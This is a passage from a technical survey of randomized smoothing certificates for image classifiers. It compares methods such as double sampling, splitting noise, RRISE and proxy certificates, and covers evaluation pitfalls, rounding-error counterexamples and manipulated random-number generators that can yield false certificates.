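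The second distribution can be the smoothing noise restricted to vectors shorter than some cutoff. Suppose 60% of the noise vectors are shorter than the cutoff, and f returns c_A for all of these and for none of the longer ones. Then p_A is 0.6 and the standard radius is 0.25σ. With a flat boundary and the same p_A, f would fail on short vectors almost as often as on long ones, because in high dimensions a vector's length is only weakly related to its component along the boundary's normal. Finding no failures among the short vectors therefore rules out a flat boundary.

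The certified radius then becomes much larger. For d = 3,072, shifting the noise by a distance r adds r² to its mean squared length, but the squared length already has a standard deviation of about 78σ². After a shift of 4.5σ, half of the noise samples are still within the cutoff, so g returns c_A up to that distance.

This assumes that f never fails within the cutoff, which sampling cannot prove. Even if 50,000 queries all agree, we can conclude only that the failure probability there is below 0.00015, at an error level of 0.0005. In the worst case, these failures could lie where the shift makes them most likely, which reduces the radius to about 2.5σ.

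Li and colleagues compute the certificate as follows.

1. Query f on 50,000 copies drawn from the smoothing noise and compute a confidence interval for p_A with error level α/2.
2. Do the same with 50,000 copies from the second distribution.
3. For a trial radius, find the pair of probabilities within the two intervals that is least favourable to c_A.
4. Compute the lowest probability of c_A that any f matching this pair could have after a shift of that length. If it exceeds one half, the radius holds.
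5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 in a binary search for the largest radius that holds.

Step 4 uses an extension of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The worst f returns a wrong class wherever the density of the shifted smoothing noise exceeds k₁ times that of the original noise plus k₂ times that of the second distribution, where k₁ and k₂ are chosen so that f matches the two probabilities. Both distributions are symmetric around x, so the calculation reduces to one-dimensional integrals and needs no further queries.

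Li and colleagues also prove that the certified radius can grow with the dimension. If f never fails within a ball that holds a fixed share of Gaussian noise, double sampling certifies a radius of at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d. That would be 7.8σ at ImageNet's dimension. The proof uses the more centrally concentrated noise of Zhang and colleagues instead of Gaussian smoothing noise, because no certificate for Gaussian smoothing can guarantee growth at this rate. In simulations, sampling error quickly suppressed the growth.

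The gains are modest. For networks trained on noisy images and smoothed with the concentrated noise, double sampling with 100,000 queries in total raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 25.5% to 34.1% on MNIST, from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with the standard certificate and strong training does as well or slightly better.

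Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in a follow-up, *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*. They kept the split into two sets of 50,000 queries but changed how fast the noise density falls off with length. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at radius 3.25 from 2.2% to 8.6%, the largest gain they report. Ordinary Gaussian noise with double sampling reached 10.1% on the same networks. The second distribution added less as the noise improved, and they suspect that Gaussian noise is the upper limit.

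### What several noises reveal about curvature

With more than two distributions, one can in principle map the whole decision boundary. Ettedgui and colleagues prove this for uniform smoothing noise. They divide the space around x into small cells and use a separate noise distribution for each. A cell in which f always returns c_A belongs to that class, and as the cells shrink, the certificate approaches the best possible one for that f. But the number of distributions needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

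Certification is far easier when the shape of the decision boundary is known in advance. If the boundary is a cone with its tip at a known point, Ettedgui and colleagues show that two uniform noises of different sizes determine the cone's angle, and hence the exact certificate. If the distance to the tip is unknown, one can first increase the noise until failures appear. Neural networks are not known to have conical boundaries, so this result does not yet provide certificates for them.

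The same idea gives a simple test of whether the standard certificate is too small. For uniform noise in a ball, if the certificate is the best possible, the probability of c_A must fall as the ball grows. On CIFAR-10, Ettedgui and colleagues found images where this probability rose when they increased the ball's radius by 0.05. The test shows that a larger certificate exists for these images, but not how much larger.

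The loss appears particularly severe with uniform noise. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball shifted by a tenth of its radius overlaps only 0.6% of its original volume. The standard certificate assumes that f fails everywhere outside the original ball, so it guarantees almost nothing after this shift, even for a classifier that always returns c_A.

With Gaussian noise, a curved boundary need not cause noticeable loss. In the earlier example of a sphere with radius 2,000, the standard radius is 0.81 and the boundary of g is also about 0.81 away, so measuring the sphere's curvature would add almost nothing to the certified radius.

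Ettedgui and colleagues did not implement a certificate with several noises. The main obstacle is computing the worst f, which needs a constant like k₁ or k₂ for every distribution. They show that Gaussian measurements reduce the required integrals to two dimensions, but fitting the constants is still a hard optimization problem.

### Changing the smoothing noise to remove sampling error

One can also choose smoothing noise that makes the probabilities easier to calculate, instead of gathering more information about the same g. The new noise defines a new g, which needs a new radius formula and usually requires retraining f.

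Levine and Feizi do this for L1 perturbations with what they call splitting noise. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a parameter λ of at least one half sets the strength of the noise. For each pixel value xᵢ, the method draws a threshold sᵢ uniformly between 0 and 2λ. If sᵢ is below 1, it splits the range into two intervals, and the method replaces xᵢ with the midpoint of the interval containing it. If sᵢ is above 1, the method replaces xᵢ with 0.5, which carries no information about the original value.

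The proof takes only a few steps. Changing a pixel value by δᵢ alters its noisy version only if the threshold falls between the old and new values, which has probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). By the union bound, the probability that any part of the noisy image changes is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. No class probability can change by more than this, so the prediction of g is stable for all perturbations with an L1 length below

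λ(p_A − p_B).

The union bound holds however strongly the thresholds depend on each other, so Levine and Feizi draw a single random number and add a fixed offset for each pixel value to get its threshold, wrapping around at 2λ. Image files store only 256 brightness levels, so the random number can be limited to 2λ × 255 possible values. Querying f once for each gives all the class probabilities exactly. The certificate then has no probability of error and can use p_B itself instead of 1 − p_A.

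The offsets matter for accuracy. At the strongest noise tested, where λ is about 6.1, 92% of the noisy images would be uniformly grey if all pixel values had the same threshold. With different offsets, each noisy image keeps some information about roughly 8% of its pixel values.

At this noise level, the method takes about 3,100 queries per image. Levine and Feizi measured 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.44 seconds for the previous best method, which adds independent uniform noise and uses 100,000 samples. At an L1 radius of 4, the best certified accuracy rose from 27% to 36%. Exact probabilities explain most of the improvement at moderate noise levels, but at high noise levels more of it comes from images with splitting noise being easier for f to classify.

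Making ordinary additive noise dependent in the same way would break the guarantee. Levine and Feizi give an example with two pixel values and a classifier that returns c_A if the first exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same random number to both leaves their difference unchanged, so the classifier always returns c_A for (0.8, 0.2) and never for (0.6, 0.4). Under the additive-noise theorem at λ = 0.5, the probability of c_A could change by at most 0.4 between these inputs, but it changes by 1.

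Splitting noise does not replace Gaussian smoothing for L2 perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L1 radius of 4 guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.07. Levine and Feizi mention a deterministic L2 method by Kao and colleagues, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions it smooths.

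## Replacing per-input sampling with a trained predictor

Every method so far samples each new input from scratch, even if the classifier has already been queried millions of times on similar inputs. Someone who certifies many inputs could instead sample in advance, train a network to predict the top-class probability p_A, and evaluate that network once per new input. *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) introduced this idea, using a network that predicts how often f returns each class under noise. Nothing limits how far a prediction can exceed the true p_A, so the resulting radius is not guaranteed.

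### RRISE

Park and colleagues supply the missing bound with a method called RRISE.

1. For each training input, query f on 10,000 noisy copies and record the share of answers each class receives.
2. Take a copy of f and retrain its final part to output these shares from the clean input alone. Call its highest output q_A.
3. On separate calibration inputs, measure how far q_A exceeds what sampling supports, and derive an offset δ from these errors.
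4. At a new input, evaluate the network once and certify the radius σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ).

The third step is conformal calibration, which turns a predictor's past errors into a bound on its next one. For each of M calibration inputs, RRISE computes a Clopper-Pearson lower bound, with error level β, on the probability of the class the network predicts, and subtracts it from q_A. The offset δ is the ⌈(M + 1)(1 − γ)⌉-th smallest of these differences, where γ is a second error level. With M = 999 and γ = 0.01, it is the 990th. If a new input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its own difference is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it exceeds δ with probability at most 1%. Allowing for errors in the sampled bound as well,

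P(p_A ≥ q_A − δ) ≥ 1 − β − γ.

This holds however poorly the network predicts, because an inaccurate network gets a large δ. The calibration also covers the predicted class. If the bound holds and q_A − δ exceeds one half, f returns that class more than half the time, so g returns it too.

At radius zero, RRISE correctly classified and certified 70.26% of CIFAR-10 images and 33.91% of images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Sampling with 10,000 queries per image certified 70.88% and 34.75%. The gap on CIFAR-100, 0.84 percentage points, was the largest on the four datasets tested. With the same calibration, the network of Bhardwaj and colleagues reached 72.79% on CIFAR-10 but only 17.76% on CIFAR-100. Park and colleagues blame its training objective, which turns random errors in the counts into a systematic bias. However, they started that network from random weights and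 RRISE from f, so the objective may not explain the whole difference.

The small gap depends on a lenient error level. Park and colleagues allowed every method in this comparison a total error level of 0.25, which is 250 times the usual 0.001. Tightening the level to 0.001 affects sampling little, lowering the typical bound from 0.597 to 0.585 at p_A = 0.6 with 10,000 queries. For RRISE, the same change moves δ from about the 75th percentile of the network's errors to beyond the 99.9th, where δ depends on the network's worst predictions.

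The offset also limits the radius. Since q_A is at most 1, RRISE cannot certify more than σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ), which is 2.33σ for δ = 0.01 and 1.64σ for δ = 0.05. Accuracy at radius zero does not measure this loss. Park and colleagues also found that average radii matched those from sampling, but they reported this for inputs whose bound on p_A was below 0.75, and whose radius was therefore below 0.67σ.

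Collecting the counts for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 500 million queries. Compared with sampling at 10,000 queries per input, RRISE therefore uses fewer queries in total only after about 50,000 certified inputs, five times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. Park and colleagues report higher thresholds, about 210,000 and 180,000 inputs, against two adaptive methods that averaged 5,883 and 7,281 queries per input. These thresholds are hard to reconcile with the 50,000 figure, because dividing 500 million by those averages gives only about 85,000 and 69,000. Voráček used roughly 500 to 4,000 queries per image with early stopping at a single chosen radius, and against that method the threshold would be between 125,000 and a million inputs.

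### What an average guarantee allows

Sampling and calibration both limit the probability of a false certificate, but over different sources of chance. For sampling, the guarantee is

for every input x: P(the radius claimed at x is too large) ≤ α,

where only the noise is random. It holds for unusual inputs and for inputs chosen by an opponent. For RRISE, the guarantee is

P(the radius claimed at a random new input is too large) ≤ β + γ,

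where the new input and the calibration set are random too. Once the network and δ are fixed, nothing random remains at a given input. The radius there is either valid or not, and repeating the calculation gives the same answer.

Suppose that 2% of a camera's images are taken at night, and that the total error level is 0.05. The network predicts 0.95 for night images, although their true p_A is 0.80. Its errors on daytime images are much smaller, so calibration gives δ = 0.03. Every night image receives a bound of 0.92 and a radius of 1.41σ, but the true p_A justifies only 0.84σ. The guarantee still holds as long as no more than 3% of all images are daytime images with too large a radius. Among 10,000 images, all 200 night images have false certificates, whereas sampling at α = 0.001 would produce an average of 0.2 among those 200.

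The error rate among certified inputs can also exceed β + γ, because this level limits false certificates as a share of all inputs, including those that receive no certificate. If the level is 0.25 and only half of all inputs are certified, up to half of the certificates could be false.

### Proxy certificates and perturbed inputs

RRISE is calibrated on clean inputs, but an attacker can violate the calibration's assumption by perturbing an input so that the network overestimates p_A. A sampled certificate remains valid even then because its guarantee holds for every input. Park and colleagues suggest monitoring and recalibration when the inputs change over time, but this would not stop perturbations tailored to individual inputs.

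The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues account for this attack. The user chooses a radius r in advance. When an input arrives, a majority vote over 50 noisy copies gives the label. The user then draws one more noisy copy and approves the label if f's score for it on that copy exceeds a threshold λ, which is set by calibration.

1. Run the standard sampling certificate at radius r on n clean inputs, which need no labels.
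2. Draw one noisy copy of each input and record its score.
3. Among the inputs that the standard certificate rejected, count how many the proxy would approve at each λ.
4. Choose the smallest λ for which (1 + count)/(n + 1) is at most α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

Inputs that pass the standard certificate do not count as errors, since no perturbation of length r can change their label. The level α_r is stricter than α to allow for the attack. By the same worst-case argument that gives the certified radius, a perturbation of length r can raise the probability of approval from b to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + r/σ). This function is concave in b, so by Jensen's inequality its average over inputs is at most its value at the average b. If the average probability of approval is at most α_r before the attack, it is therefore at most α afterward, even if the attacker perturbs every input in the worst way.

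The correction makes large radii difficult. With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, α_r is 0.016 at r = 0.25, 0.0041 at r = 0.5 and 0.0008 at r = 0.75. Because of the extra 1 in the fourth step, α_r = 0.0008 requires at least about 1,200 calibration inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 200 to 500, so they could not use their proxy to approve any input at that radius. The table shows their results on ImageNet with a 50-layer network, using 2,000 queries per image for the standard certificate.

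| Radius r | Certified by sampling | Approved by proxy | Approved by proxy but not certified by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | none | none |

Approval takes one query and the label takes 50, so the total falls from 2,000 queries to 51. Increasing the number of noisy copies of each calibration input to 20,000 extends the range. With this change and a larger network, the proxy approved 38.9% of images at r = 0.75, where sampling certified 59.8%.

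Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a fallback that runs the standard certificate whenever the proxy rejects. At r = 0.14, it averaged 829 queries and accepted 72.4% of images. That is 2.3 points more than sampling alone, and the whole gain comes from images that the proxy approved but sampling did not certify. At r = 0.5, the fallback saved only about a quarter of the queries. Early stopping can save more while keeping the guarantee for each input, and it can be combined with the fallback.

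The proof treats the label as the exact output of g. But near the edge of a certified ball, the top class may barely have a majority, so a vote over 50 noisy copies can easily return another class. The level α does not cover this error. Still, in the paper's test with a gradient attack on CIFAR-10, the measured rate of false approvals stayed below 2% at every radius.

Their results by class show that errors do concentrate in some classes, though less severely than in the night example. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, the proxy approved 2.8% of all images without support from the standard certificate, within the limit of 2.97%, but the share for trucks was 3.5%. The differences were larger among approved images, where 12% of cats and deer lacked that support, compared with 4% of ships. Some of these images may still be robust, because the standard certificate can reject robust inputs. Calibrating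 each class separately would reduce the imbalance, but it requires more data and cannot protect a group that nobody has identified.

The single noisy copy comes from *One Sample Is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, a 2025 paper by the same three researchers. Its method certifies a set of labels that should contain the true label with a chosen probability, averaged over inputs. To guarantee 90% under perturbations of length 0.25 with σ = 0.5, it calibrates the sets to contain the true label for 96.3% of unperturbed inputs, using one noisy copy of each. A perturbation can then lower the average to 90% at worst. The set may change under the perturbation, so the method doesn't certify that g keeps its prediction.

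### Laplace-bridged smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the noisy queries with a formula and needs no training on class counts.

1. Evaluate the network once at x, and compute how its last hidden layer responds to small changes in the input.
2. Treat this response as linear. Gaussian noise on the input then gives approximately Gaussian class scores, with a mean and covariance that can be calculated. The method adds a term for uncertainty in the weights of the final layer.
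3. Convert the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion is the Laplace bridge, and it ignores correlations between class scores.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often c_A has the highest probability, and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to the count.

Sampling ten or even 1,000 probabilities is much faster than running the network. Certification time fell from 9.8 seconds with standard sampling to 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the time for a compact network fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds, a factor of 494. Voráček's betting method took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in the same comparison, so on a fast graphics card it gives much of the saving without the approximation.

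The Clopper-Pearson bound in the last step covers only the randomness of the Dirichlet samples. If the Dirichlet distribution gives c_A too high a probability, drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of that incorrect probability. The paper's main theorem bounds the difference between the Gaussian and Dirichlet descriptions when the covariance of the scores is small. It does not cover the linear approximation in step 2, and the certificate does not correct for either error. The proof also uses Dirichlet parameters that match the mean and covariance, while the algorithm calculates its parameters with a different formula.

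The linear approximation is the most doubtful step. It is accurate for small changes, but smoothing noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7 on a CIFAR-10 image. A network trained only on clean images can be stable very close to x but fail almost everywhere at a distance of 27.7.

The reported results suggest that this is what happened. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, Laplace-bridged smoothing certified 85.4% of images correctly at radius zero with σ = 0.5. Standard sampling certified only 8.4% for a network trained the same way. Sampling error cannot explain this gap, because 100,000 queries are enough to detect any p_A more than about 0.005 above one half. If the two networks are equivalent, then for at least 77% of all images, the method estimated p_A above one half but sampling found no such majority. Training with noise raised the sampled figure from 8.4% to 63.4%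 but slightly lowered the method's certified accuracy. The method's radii therefore should not count as certificates for g. Its estimates could be calibrated as RRISE does, but with errors this large, the offset would probably leave no positive radius for a network trained without noise.

### Reusing samples after a model changes

Sampling in advance need not weaken the guarantee if the samples come from the same input. Developers often modify a trained network slightly, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits, and must then renew every certificate. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh et al., 2024) reuses the samples from the original network. If the two networks disagree on a noisy copy of the input with probability ζ, the modified network's top-class probability is at least p_A − ζ. Combining a lower bound on p_A from the old samples with an upper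 bound on ζ from a few new ones, each with error level α/2, therefore gives a valid certificate for the modified network.

The method saves queries because the Clopper-Pearson bound is tightest when the probability is close to zero. Suppose 2% of 100,000 old queries disagreed with c_A, which gives p_A ≥ 0.978 at α/2 = 0.0005. If the new network agrees with the old one on all 1,000 stored noise vectors, ζ is at most 0.0076, and the new top-class probability is at least 0.970. Reaching that bound from scratch would take roughly 3,000 queries. Ugare and colleagues report speedups of up to 4.1 times. This saves far less than RRISE, but the error level still applies to each input separately.

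## Comparing schemes at equal cost and checking a certificate

Published reductions in computation range from about fourfold to almost 500-fold, but each study used its own networks, radii, error levels and way of measuring computation. A fair comparison would follow these rules.

1. Use the same f, σ, test inputs, error level and type of guarantee for every scheme.
2. Count every query, including those spent on guessing the class, finding a direction and inputs that end without a certificate. Count gradient computations separately, and measure running time on the same machine.
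3. Divide any work done in advance by the number of inputs to be certified, and state that number.
4. Choose settings such as the shift length on separate inputs.
5. Run each scheme at several total budgets, and report certified accuracy at several radii for each.

Counting the queries used to find a direction can change which scheme is better. For a flat boundary at 3σ, 10,000 guided queries match about 12,000 random ones, even with the exact normal. A label-only search on a CIFAR-10 image takes about 8,600 queries to reach a cosine of 0.8, so the guided scheme would use about 18,600 queries to match fewer than 12,000 random ones. Queries used for training matter just as much. The 500 million that Park and colleagues need come to 50,000 per image if the user certifies only the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

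Schemes must be compared at several query budgets because their ranking can change with the budget. With a million queries, the same guided scheme matches random sampling with 43 million. The comparison must also include random sampling at the smaller budgets. Seferis and colleagues found that random sampling loses only part of the radius when the number of queries falls tenfold, so a new method that uses a tenth of the queries and gives a slightly smaller radius may be no better than random sampling with fewer queries.

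Schemes must be compared at the same σ because, at equal p_A, doubling σ doubles the radius. Choosing σ separately for each input can also make the certificate false. Súkeník and colleagues construct a two-dimensional example in which such a method gives a certified radius above 50, although the prediction changes within that radius.

Using the same inputs also makes small differences easier to detect. If a scheme certifies 40% of 500 images, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a two-point lead on different images could easily be due to chance. On the same images, the comparison depends only on the images that just one scheme certifies. If 15 of these favour the first scheme and 5 the second, the lead is still two points, but a split at least this uneven would occur only 4% of the time if the schemes were equally good.

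### Why the average certified radius misleads

Many studies summarize their results with the average certified radius, which counts misclassified inputs as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can achieve an arbitrarily large average, given enough queries. On a test set with two equally common classes, they compare such a classifier with one that classifies every input correctly with p_A = 0.9. The table gives the average radius of each for σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

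| Queries per input | Always the same class | p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of queries increases, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. At 100,000 queries, the constant classifier has a radius of about 1.9, compared with about 1.3 for the other, because its radius keeps growing while the other's cannot exceed 1.28.

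The average also increases when a model improves on inputs that are already easy. With 100,000 queries, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Sun and colleagues point out that this adds as much to the average as raising p_A from zero to 0.76 on an input that was previously misclassified.

To show that this matters in practice, they trained a network to exploit the average radius. They discarded hard images during training, repeated easy ones more often, and searched for noise vectors that still fooled the network on the easy images. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this raised the average radius to 0.760, from 0.562 with ordinary noise training, and was the highest of the seven methods they compared. Certified accuracy rose from 9.4% to 29.0% at radius 1.5 but fell from 68.7% to 59.3% at radius zero. Whether this is an improvement depends on the radius the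 user needs, so the average alone is not enough to judge it.

When f is fixed and only the sampling scheme changes, the average radius can also mislead because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) compares the radii from its trained predictor with sampled ones. For the smallest network at σ = 0.25, the predicted radius was above the sampled one on 20.8% of the test images, by 0.139 on average, and below it on 33.1%, by 0.126 on average. The predictor's average radius was therefore only about 0.013 below the sampled average, which would make the predictor look slightly cautious. Some of the higher radii may still be valid, since a sampled radius is itself a lower bound.

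Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius. When budgets differ, they recommend instead reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with a large sample. We cannot use this distribution to rank two sampling schemes, because both estimate the same p_A. Reporting it once is still useful because it shows how many inputs lie far enough from the boundary for a guide to help.

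### Tests with a known answer

On a real network, nobody knows p_A, so a radius that is too large goes unnoticed. The simplest way to test the certification code is to run it on a linear classifier that fails when the noise component along a chosen unit vector v exceeds r, because the top-class probability p_A is then exactly Φ(r/σ). One repeats the certification many times with fresh noise and counts the runs in which the lower bound lies above the true p_A, which are called overclaims.

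At α = 0.001, a valid procedure produces at most 10 overclaims on average in 10,000 runs. The count varies by chance, but a count of 21 or more has a probability of only about 0.0016, so it is strong evidence of a fault.

A test of a certificate should use the same α as the real certificates, because a faulty bound can be harder to detect at a larger α. For example, suppose the Clopper-Pearson bound is replaced at α = 0.001 with the normal approximation, which adds 3.09 estimated standard errors to the observed failure rate. With r = 3σ and 10,000 queries, about 13.5 failures are expected. The Clopper-Pearson bound overclaims only if three or fewer appear, which happens in about 7 of 10,000 runs. The normal approximation overclaims if five or fewer appear, which happens in about 77 of 10,000 runs, nearly eight times the permitted rate. At α = 0.05, its error rate would be only 1.6 times the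 permitted rate.

Smaller faults take more runs to detect. Checking an ordinary bound after 10, 14 and 18 queries, as in the earlier example, has an error rate of 0.0019. In 10,000 runs, it would produce 21 or more overclaims only about one time in three. In 100,000 runs, it would produce about 190, while a valid procedure would average at most 100.

The test's sensitivity also depends on p_A. With 100 queries, the ordinary bound never exceeds 0.933, so a test with a higher p_A would record no errors even if the code reused queries or checked the bound too often within those 100. The test is most sensitive when p_A is just below a value the bound can take, where the error rate of a correct implementation is closest to α.

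The linear test also detects wrong importance weights in guided sampling. If the code omits the constant s²/2 from the weight exp(−sy + s²/2), a shift of 3 makes the estimated failure probability 90 times too small, and the radius rises from 3σ to about 4.2σ. With the half-and-half mixture, one can also check the weights during real certifications, because they must average 1 over all copies, whether or not f fails. With 10,000 copies, the standard error of this average is at most 0.01.

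The earlier example with two flat boundary pieces, at 2.5σ and 3σ, can test what happens when the guide is incomplete, because the guide misses the nearer piece. A linear classifier cannot test this. The test must compare each bound with the true p_A, 0.9924. Checking only for changed predictions would miss some invalid bounds, because a claimed radius between 2.43σ and 2.5σ comes from a bound above p_A, but the prediction of g does not change within that radius.

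Linear tests are also too easy for methods that extrapolate from the network's behaviour close to x. The linear approximation in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, for example, is exact for a linear network. A harder test uses a classifier that returns c_A inside a sphere centred on x and another class outside it. In 3,072 dimensions, with σ = 0.5 and a sphere of radius 28, the chi-squared distribution gives q = 0.21. The boundary is 56σ from x, so a method that treats it as flat would estimate q as practically zero.

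Testing a trained predictor requires certifying many fresh inputs rather than the same one repeatedly, estimating p_A for each by sampling, and counting the overclaims.

### When an attack disproves a certificate

An attack can also test a certificate, but a single majority vote for another class does not prove that the certificate is false. Voráček and Hein raise this objection to an attack by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, whose result they could not reproduce. If c_A has a probability of 0.52 at the attacked point, g still returns c_A, but a vote over 100 noisy copies puts another class ahead about 31% of the time. An attack that tries 20 such points will almost certainly find an apparent counterexample.

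To confirm a counterexample to a certificate, the attacker should fix the point, draw fresh noise, and use a confidence bound to show that the probability of c_A is below one half. Even a confirmed counterexample may come from one of the few false certificates that the error level permits.

### Rounding errors and their repair

A procedure can pass every statistical test above and still give false certificates because of rounding. In Voráček and Hein's counterexample, f recognises noisy copies of a known value a by checking whether subtracting a from the noisy value x and adding it back reproduces x exactly. It usually does if x is a noisy copy of a, but rounding often changes the result if x is a noisy copy of another value. With a = 210/255, the check succeeded for practically all noisy copies of a but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0, so g predicts differently at a and at 0.

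The effect is much stronger in images, because the classifier can check thousands of values at once. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that recognises noisy copies of a given CIFAR-10 image, and the standard procedure certified a radius of 3.81 with σ = 1. Raising 512 randomly chosen values by one brightness step, a perturbation of length less than 0.09, reduced the probability of the certified class to 0.2 or less. The radius theorem assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, but in floating-point arithmetic they can be almost completely separate.

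Standard network layers can implement such a classifier. Voráček and Hein warn that a company could build one into its product to obtain false certificates on a leaked test set while behaving normally on all other images.

Their repair rounds each noisy image to whole brightness steps before f receives it. Since f depends only on the rounded image, the procedure can draw the rounded values directly, by comparing random 64-bit integers with sufficiently precise precomputed thresholds. For 100,000 noisy ImageNet images, the probability that even one value is wrong is below 0.000004. In the one-dimensional counterexample, where the two points are 0.82 apart, the repaired procedure certified a radius of only 0.6.

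The repair adds almost no time if all images share one set of noise vectors. Certification then took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 for the standard procedure. Drawing new noise for every image took 31.70 seconds. Sharing keeps the guarantee for each image, but false certificates may then occur together, so corrections that assume independent errors no longer apply. In the main comparison on 500 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This gives no sign that rounding affects ordinary networks much, but the repair removes that doubt.

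Guided schemes would need more work. Shifted noise has a different mean for each pixel value, so the thresholds differ too, and the weights must be ratios of the rounded probabilities. The known half-space probability Φ(−b) is also only approximate for rounded noise.

Voráček and Hein also mention a simpler fault, in which the answer of f depends on earlier queries and so violates an assumption of the binomial count. A network whose normalization layers use statistics from the current batch has a similar problem, because each answer depends on the other noisy copies in the batch.

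### Weak or manipulated random numbers

The noise can also be wrong. Dahiya and colleagues modified PCG64, NumPy's default random-number generator, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 queries each at σ = 0.25. Their most effective attack made negative noise values positive. When it changed all of them, the certified radius grew by more than half for 28% of the images that the normal and manipulated procedures classified the same way. The largest increase was 81-fold. When it changed only some of the values, 9% of the radii still grew by more than half.

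Part of the explanation may be that positive noise brightens the whole image. The noise values vary around their new mean with a standard deviation of 0.6σ, so the network receives a brighter but less noisy image. Each noise vector keeps the same length, so checking lengths would not reveal the change.

Standard tests can miss such attacks. Three of the tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, detected all the modified generators when given samples of a million bits. But they reliably detected the two subtlest versions only with samples above 100,000 bits, and the recommended minimum for these tests is 100 bits. A test for Gaussian noise, run on 5,000 values, caught most of the modified generators it was applied to but missed a version that occasionally made the noise values smaller.

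Dahiya and colleagues recommend checking Gaussian noise with several tests on about 100,000 values, and consider continuous testing with the NIST suite too slow. Simple averages are much faster to compute. A run of 10,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 image uses about 31 million noise values. If one value in a thousand had changed from negative to positive, the mean would be off by almost nine standard errors. The average fourth power can reveal too many or too few extreme values.

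Varying v in the linear classifier can help here too. A vector with equal entries for all pixel values is very sensitive to noise with a nonzero mean, but the effect of a wrong distribution shape largely averages out over thousands of values. A vector that selects a single pixel value is better at revealing a wrong shape. None of these checks can rule out deliberate manipulation, because an attacker who knows them can design noise that passes.

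### The schemes side by side

The table marks each entry as documented in a published study or derived by calculation. No published study seems to have certified a smoothed classifier with either guided scheme, so the guided rows are derived. Their query figures assume a flat boundary at 3σ whose normal is known exactly, and they exclude the queries used in the search. The weighted scheme is the half-and-half mixture with the betting bound, and the control variate is the count of unexpected failures.

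| Scheme | Model access | Queries per input | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fixed size | Documented: class labels | Documented: usually 100,000 | Documented: error level α for each input | Documented: no radius above about 3.8σ |
| Random, adaptive | Documented: class labels | Documented: Voráček averaged roughly 500 to 4,000 for one chosen radius on CIFAR-10 | Documented: α for each input, wherever sampling stops | Derived: no decision when p_A is very close to the threshold |
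| Guided, weighted | Derived: labels suffice, but gradients make the search much cheaper | Derived: 100,000 do the work of about 700,000 random ones | Derived: α for each input if the weights have a known maximum | Derived: radius too large if the weights are uncapped and the guide misses a boundary piece |
| Guided, control variate | Derived: as above, but in practice gradients, because the direction must be accurate | Derived: 100,000 do the work of about 2.8 million random ones | Derived: α for each input if the half-space is fixed in advance | Derived: almost no gain at a cosine of 0.9 |
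| Trained predictor | Documented: Park and colleagues retrain part of f, which requires its weights | Documented: one network evaluation. Derived: about 500 million queries in advance for CIFAR-10 | Documented: an average over inputs, and only after calibration | Documented: without calibration, *Accelerated Smoothing* exceeds the sampled radius on 19 to 23% of images. Derived: with calibration, errors can concentrate in one group of inputs |
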